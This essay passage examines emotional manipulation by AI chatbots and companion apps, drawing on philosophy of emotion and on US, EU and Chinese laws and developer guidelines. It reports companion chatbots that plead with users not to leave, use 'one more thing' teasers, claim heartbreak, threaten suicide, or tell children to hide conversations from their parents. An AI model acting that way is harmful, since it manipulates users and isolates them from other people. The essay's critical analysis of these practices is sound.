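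Her anger is fitting, meaning that it suits the facts it responds to. Fear fits danger, grief fits loss and anger fits a wrong. A fitting emotion must also be in proportion to those facts. Fury at the manager is proportionate to what he did, but extending it to everyone who sells sofas would be excessive.

Whether an emotion fits doesn't depend on whether it's pleasant or useful. In a 2000 article, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. They imagine a rich, generous and touchy friend who will stop sharing his wealth if he suspects that you envy him. You have an excellent reason not to envy him, but his possessions are no less enviable for that. Similarly, Nadia's anger may keep her awake, raise her blood pressure and spoil her weekend, but this harm doesn't show that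 her manager treated her fairly.

A chatbot that aims to make people feel better can easily make this mistake. "Being angry will only hurt you" may be true. "He was probably under a lot of pressure" is also meant to comfort Nadia, but it is a claim about the manager that the chatbot has no evidence for. If she accepts it, she'll sleep better but have a slightly inaccurate view of what happened to her. This could be manipulation on Noggle's account, even though it's kind, if whoever designed the reply knew it would talk people out of accurate judgments. It would be manipulation on Klenk's account if the operator calmed everyone the same way because calm users give higher ratings, without caring whether they had reason to be angry.

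The Oxford philosopher Amia Srinivasan's 2018 article on the aptness of anger explains what Nadia would lose. Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt even when it makes things worse for the angry person. It is a way of appreciating an injustice, somewhat as being moved by a painting is a way of appreciating its beauty. People who suffer injustice often have to choose between feeling the anger their situation deserves and protecting themselves by staying calm. Srinivasan considers having to choose a further injustice, which she calls affective injustice.

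Alfred Archer and Georgina Mills developed this idea in 2019 by asking what people do when others press them to control their anger. The victim of a wrong then has to manage the anger. Victims can turn their attention elsewhere or reinterpret what happened, but then they lose sight of the wrong. If they keep the wrong in mind instead, suppressing the anger is likely to harm them.

These arguments are mostly about oppressed groups who are told to be more polite, and one unfair dismissal is a smaller matter, but the app's two suggestions are recognisable. The breathing exercise turns her attention elsewhere, and the remark about her manager reinterprets what he did. If the app did this every time she mentioned the shop, she might no longer feel strongly enough to make a legal claim before the deadline. An app with a million users could do the same to all those who had been badly treated at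 work, and they would never find out that they shared a complaint.

If Nadia writes, "Calm me down, I've got to be up at six," because she has to take her child to swimming at eight, the app should help her even though her anger is justified. A person who is right to be furious may decide that she has been furious enough for one day, just as a widow may take a break from grieving.

It could reply, "What he did was unfair, and it will still be unfair tomorrow. Do you want to put those delivery records somewhere safe, and then we'll get you to sleep?" After that, it can suggest the breathing exercise. This partly avoids Archer and Mills's dilemma, because she can put her anger aside for the night without having to forget its cause or pretend it isn't there. The app has only her account, so if it's unclear whether the dismissal was unfair, it can say, "From what you've told me, you have every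 reason to be angry."

Archer and Mills would have reason to worry about her request. Some people ask for help calming down because a boss, a husband or a teacher has told them for years that their anger is ugly. The app can't tell whether she is one of them, and questioning her about it at eleven at night would be presumptuous. But it can offer other kinds of help too. If she says she doesn't want to calm down, it should help her just as readily to write an angry letter, which she can reread in the morning before she sends it.

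### Relief without manipulation

Suppose the breathing exercise comes from a wellbeing app that Nadia's former employer pays for, which she can use until the end of the month. The words and the effect on her pulse are the same, but the employer doesn't want her to make a claim, so it benefits if she calms down and stays calm. So we have to ask whose purpose the influence serves. Most operators have mixed purposes, and there's nothing wrong with a company making money by helping people sleep. A useful test is whether the operator would still want to send the message if it shortened the conversation or lost the company a customer. An operator would still want to send "Good night" in those cases, but not "Before you go, I want to say one more thing."

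A good purpose isn't enough if the method depends on falsehood or pressure. An app might plead with a lonely man to stay because its designers believe he is safer talking to it than drinking alone. They could tell him they're worried about him and offer to keep him company. They shouldn't have the companion claim that it will be heartbroken, because he would then stay out of pity for someone who isn't suffering. Pressure is wrong even when every word is true. An app that mentioned the dangers of drinking each time he tried to close it would be nagging him.

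It also matters whether the user would endorse the influence if someone explained it to her. Nadia could read a full account of how the app calmed her down and be content, since she asked for it and nothing in the account would surprise her. A breathing exercise works just as well on someone who knows what it's for. But if the app added a note under its teaser saying, "We say this because people stay about a minute longer when we do," most people would feel silly for having asked what the one more thing was, and next time they would probably just leave.

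A user's endorsement isn't enough to make the influence acceptable, because endorsement is least reliable in the people who most need protection. Someone who has spent a year reassuring a companion that acts insecure may say she likes to feel needed, but she may have come to like it because the companion acted needy. In her case, the companion's false claim to need her matters more than her approval of it.

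The case of the woman with the jealous vampire is different. She chose him for her own entertainment, she knows nobody is really holding her arm, and if someone explained the scene to her, she would say she had asked for it. He can be as possessive as she likes inside the story. But if she writes that she really has to go because her bus is coming, she is no longer playing, and the reply should be an ordinary goodbye.

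## Laws and developers' rules on emotional influence

From 1 January 2027, companies that offer companion apps in Washington and Oregon will have to take reasonable measures to stop the apps from pleading with children who want to leave. Neither state's new law requires this for adults. Most recent American laws follow this pattern. They make companies tell every user a few facts, but most of their limits on how a chatbot may play on feelings apply only to users under 18.

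Consent plays a small part in all these rules, though lawmakers could have given it more weight, as mental health law does with a patient's written wishes. An adult's consent rarely matters under the American laws because they restrict so little of what a chatbot may do to adults. The European and Chinese rules restrict more, but a user's consent doesn't by itself make a banned practice lawful.

### Disclosure for everyone, limits for children

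By September 2026 twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were in force by then, and those of Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and to detect talk of suicide and refer the user to help. Ten also add protections for minors. Connecticut's are the broadest, forbidding a company to offer minors any companion chatbot that it could reasonably foresee is capable of certain harmful interactions.

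California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots but has no rule on emotional manipulation, even of children. Most of its duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill*. The law (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. The operator must disclose that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit material. An app that met these requirements could still answer a twelve-year-old's goodbye with "I need you!" Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for at least $1,000.

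California has since adopted much stronger protections for children in Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. Its main rules start on 1 July 2027. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is capable of emotion, simulating romantic interest, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. By default, a child's use is limited to one hour per session and two hours per day, push notifications are off, and the chatbot doesn't carry past conversations into new ones. Parents can change these defaults, but their consent doesn't waive the rules on what the chatbot says.

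The new law also deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and does not delay the deletion. California laws normally take effect on the following 1 January, so children seem likely to lose the old break reminders six months before the new rules begin.

### The goodbye clauses in Washington and Oregon

Washington's and Oregon's companion chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" when the user is a known minor or the chatbot is aimed at minors. These techniques include simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment because the user wants to end a conversation, cut down on use or delete the account. Oregon Legislative Assembly's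 *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) has a similar clause, but it refers to "unsolicited messages" of simulated distress and also covers other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor tries to leave.

The two clauses closely match the pleas in the farewell study, but neither mentions the "one more thing" teaser, which kept people talking longest. Washington's definition requires prolonging an "emotional relationship", and lawyers could argue about whether curiosity does that. A company that wanted to keep children talking might well switch to teasers.

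Washington's law puts one real limit on what adults can have from a chatbot. Operators must tell every user that the chatbot isn't human, at the start and at least every three hours, and must take reasonable measures to stop it from claiming to be human. Tobey and colleagues note that several other states apply such a rule only to minors. The law makes no exception for role play, so the operator must still take these measures when a user asks her companion chatbot to play a sailor who swears he is human.

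### New York's twelve banned features

A New York law for users of all ages has been in effect since 5 November 2025, according to the Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, and requires a suicide protocol and regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

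New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature. Hardly anyone would defend some of them, such as encouraging suicide or telling a child to keep secrets. But the list also includes outputs which suggest that the chatbot has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user, as well as flattery, unprompted questions about the user's emotions, and emotional appeals, whether "prompted or unprompted". The operator therefore may not supply an emotional appeal even if a fifteen-year-old asks for one. The law doesn't let parents agree on a child's behalf either, and contract terms that try to waive liability are void. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 for each violation.

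The law's protections for children also affect adults, because an operator may offer the twelve features only to users it has determined to be adults by an approved method. Under the law's fallback rules, which apply until the state issues its own, users can't pass this check just by saying they are over 18. An adult who refuses to be checked therefore gets the child's version. To limit the intrusion, the operator must offer at least one method that doesn't rely on government identification or that keeps the user anonymous.

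The law covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, not only companion apps. It exempts tools such as customer service bots that can't discuss anything else. Brinsa (2026) points out in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the law can include a general assistant.

However, this law places no restrictions on AI companions once a user has proved she is an adult. After the woman whose sister won't speak to her had passed the age check, her companion could tell her it was heartbroken without her. The check would confirm that she was old enough to consent to this, but nobody would have asked her whether she consented.

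General consumer law may protect users in some cases. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI for allegedly hurting children and deceiving adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). But such lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a chatbot's "I need you!" may be unfair without misleading anyone about a fact.

### Why children are treated differently

Washington's legislature explains its reasons in the law, finding that companion chatbots can imitate affection and adapt to a user's emotions, and that minors are at greater risk of confusing artificial with human interaction and becoming emotionally dependent. One test in New York's law is whether an output could deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors". Alexis Hiniker, one of the two researchers who interviewed young adults about their AI romances, told Government Technology that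 she had seen transcripts in which chatbots told children, "you don't have to tell your parents, you can just talk to me."

A thirteen-year-old can understand that a chatbot isn't a person, but she will find it harder to foresee how a friend who is never bored, busy or offended will affect her other friendships, because she has had few to compare it with. She has also met fewer people who were nice to her because they wanted something than most adults have. Adults make these mistakes too, but a child's parents normally share responsibility for her decisions, and a chatbot that encourages secrecy shuts them out.

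A doctor can assess whether a particular child understands a decision. Because a chatbot can't, the law uses age, which a company can at least check. As a result, some sixteen-year-olds get protection they don't need. A worse problem is that protection can end overnight, when a user reaches the age limit. A rule that applied only to minors would not have helped the woman whose AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to leave, because she had begun her AI romances as an adult.

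There is also little evidence for a sharp difference at 18. Most trials of companion chatbots recruited adults, and several found that attachment or pressure affected them. The trials don't show how the risk to children compares, because researchers could not ethically run some of them on children. Caution justifies stricter rules for children, but it doesn't justify having almost no rules for adults.

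### European rules on method and harm

The main ban on manipulation in the European Union's AI Act covers adults as well as children. Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely.

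A company can break these rules without intending to distort anyone's behaviour if its system has that effect, so they can matter for an operator that simply keeps whichever farewell produces the longest sessions. But the harm must be serious. A teaser that keeps someone in the app for another minute and a half won't qualify. Months of dependence that lead a user to lose their job might, and the Act's preamble says that harm can build up over time, but the user would have to show that the app was responsible.

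Consent isn't an exception to either ban. It can still affect the outcome, because someone who asked for an influence and understands it is less likely to have had their decision impaired. The preamble also protects lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as obtaining the patient's explicit consent. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion largely by whether the influence is open and respects the person's autonomy. A companion that explains why it suggests a breathing exercise would therefore be more likely to count as lawful persuasion.

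An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 left these bans in place, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) explains that the amendment added two more, which apply from 2 December 2026. Both concern sexual imagery rather than emotional influence. The amendment also didn't delay the Act's transparency duties, according to Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. One of these duties is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious.

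### China's limits on dependence

China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services began as a draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025. The draft went further for adults than the American laws. It prohibited emotional manipulation and barred providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or make them dependent, with no exception for adults who were happy to become dependent. Companionship services had to let users leave easily and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. Minors needed a guardian's consent to use emotional companionship services. Details may have changed in the final version.

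One provision would have barred services from imitating an older user's relatives. This would have ruled out imitating Frank's voice for Irene, even if she had chosen it soon after her diagnosis. The draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to step in when they found extreme distress or addiction. This could protect people, but companies would have to monitor the moods of users who had never agreed to it.

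### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

The companies that build the most widely used assistants have written rules of their own. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets Claude appeal to someone's emotions only if the appeal is accurate and relevant, and rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It says that influencing someone in a way Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing is a warning sign. Claude may give emotional support, but should also care whether the person has other sources of it. Companies that build products on Claude may adjust its behaviour but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

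Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts a person's reliance on Claude if the person would "endorse" it on reflection. This imagined consent is a stricter standard than clicking to agree, because it depends on what the person would think with time and information. But Claude has to guess the answer from a conversation, which is hardest when the person is already attached to Claude.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids steering users through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could contribute to isolation or to emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI placed it at the "root" level, so neither users nor companies that build on its models can switch it off. The Model Spec also gives adults considerable freedom to choose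 an assistant's tone and to set up fiction. A user can therefore ask for affection, but the model must still avoid making her more isolated, even if she consents.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. However, OpenAI set the standard, chose the conversations and used an automated grader, and it has since replaced the model. An outside test of how current models answer goodbyes would be more informative. Users also can't enforce either company's document as they could a law, and the company can rewrite it.

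### An adult who asks to feel missed

Leon, a 58-year-old truck driver, has lived alone since his divorce. He tells his companion app, "Whenever I say I'm off, make me feel missed. Nobody does that any more." The app could answer his next goodbye with "I'll miss you. Watch the ice on the pass," or with "Please don't go yet. It's so lonely here without you."

His request is about as clear as consent can be, at least for the first reply. He chose the feeling and the moment, and he knows the companion is software. The second reply gives him the same feeling but also makes it harder for him to leave, which he didn't ask for.

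| Rule | What matters most | Leon, if the operator knows he is an adult | A sixteen-year-old with the same request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, from January 2027 | Age | Both replies are lawful | Neither is, even though she asked |
| California, SB 243 | Disclosure | Both are lawful | Both are lawful |
| California, Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Age, then method | Both are lawful | The operator must try to prevent both, if "I'll miss you" counts as claiming emotion |
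| Washington, from January 2027 | Disclosure for adults, method for minors | Both are lawful, with regular notices that it isn't human | The operator must try to prevent the second, and probably the first |
| Oregon, from January 2027 | Age, method and whether she asked | Both are lawful | Doubtful, despite her request |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Method and harm | Both are lawful unless they distort his decisions and are likely to harm him significantly | The same test, but her age may count as a vulnerability |
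| China's draft of December 2025 | Dependence and method | The first is probably lawful, the second doubtful | She would also need her guardian's consent |

If Leon refuses an age check in New York, the app has to treat him like the sixteen-year-old and can't say it will miss him. Something similar could happen from July 2027 in California, where operators can choose not to determine users' ages if they give everyone the children's protections. If his app's operator chose this cheaper way to comply, Leon would lose the goodbye he wanted.

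In the Oregon case, the second reply would probably be prohibited even though the sixteen-year-old asked for it. Her request might take the reply outside the ban on "unsolicited" distress, but the reply also tries to arouse sympathy, and another clause requires operators to prevent statements that simulate emotional dependence on a minor.

Claude and ChatGPT would probably both give Leon the first reply, as part of a character he had asked for. The second would be hard to reconcile with either company's rules. Under Anthropic's constitution, the problem would be that the companion was playing on his loneliness with a false claim. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the problem would be the effect on his life outside the app. If he asked for the first reply every night for a year, OpenAI's rule would give the model more reason to ask about his brother or his old friends, whether or not he wanted that.

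The app should say that it will miss him, because he asked it to, it takes one line, and he can still drive off. After a few weeks, the app could ask whether the goodbyes have started to make leaving harder. Like the woman with the jealous vampire, he can also have a scene in which someone begs him to stay, but only until he really has to go.

### When a ban takes away comfort

The main objection to broad bans is that they stop chatbots from comforting users as well as from pressuring them. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) acknowledges that companion chatbots can offer users support and comfort. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes bills like these as an attempt to "regulate loneliness".

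The best examples of this objection come from New York's law. According to Brinsa, the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection and AI nonprofit, asks about a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that," which could be encouragement but could also count as flattery. The law also restricts using personal information that the child gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. In the group's example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts, and the chatbot may not be allowed to take the allergy into account. A girl who says on Monday that her father is in hospital would have to explain it again on Tuesday.

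A single sentence might violate the law, because the law covers what a chatbot does "at any point" in an interaction. Cautious companies will probably remove more warmth than the law requires. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that the wording leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, goes further and says the law could force companies to restrict tutoring and homework tools. The group has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the peanut example would be a problem no matter who raised it.

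In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed a ban on offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, such as encouraging self-harm (California Legislature, *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2025). He had a similar worry, that the ban would end up keeping children away from these products altogether. Adam's Law, which he signed a year later, instead requires reasonable measures and independent audits, so one odd sentence from a chatbot is less likely to put a careful company in breach.

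Disclosure doesn't stop pressure, though requiring it and leaving the rest to users would be simpler. Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, told Washington legislators that a notice every three hours can't counter a steady stream of manipulation. In *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, Pincus says the strongest technique is the chatbot's habit of calling itself "I". That seems exaggerated, since "I can't open that file" puts no pressure on anyone. But the point about notices is sound, because a reminder at the start of a chat, or three hours into it, will nearly always miss the moment when the user says goodbye. Also, the people who politely reassured Jessie before leaving already knew that she was a chatbot.

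Pincus also objected that the ban on manipulative techniques protected only minors. Oregon's goodbye clause suggests a way to extend the ban to adults without depriving them of much comfort. A law could stop companion apps from sending unsolicited messages of distress or guilt when a user of any age tries to leave. Leon could still have his goodbye, because he asked for it, and so could someone who enjoys a possessive character in a story. The law should also name the teaser, because otherwise companies would have a reason to use it more.

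Much would then depend on what counts as asking. An operator could include a pre-ticked box on the sign-up screen labelled "I'd like my companion to miss me." To prevent this, the setting would have to be off by default, and users who turned it on would have to be able to turn it off again without the companion commenting.
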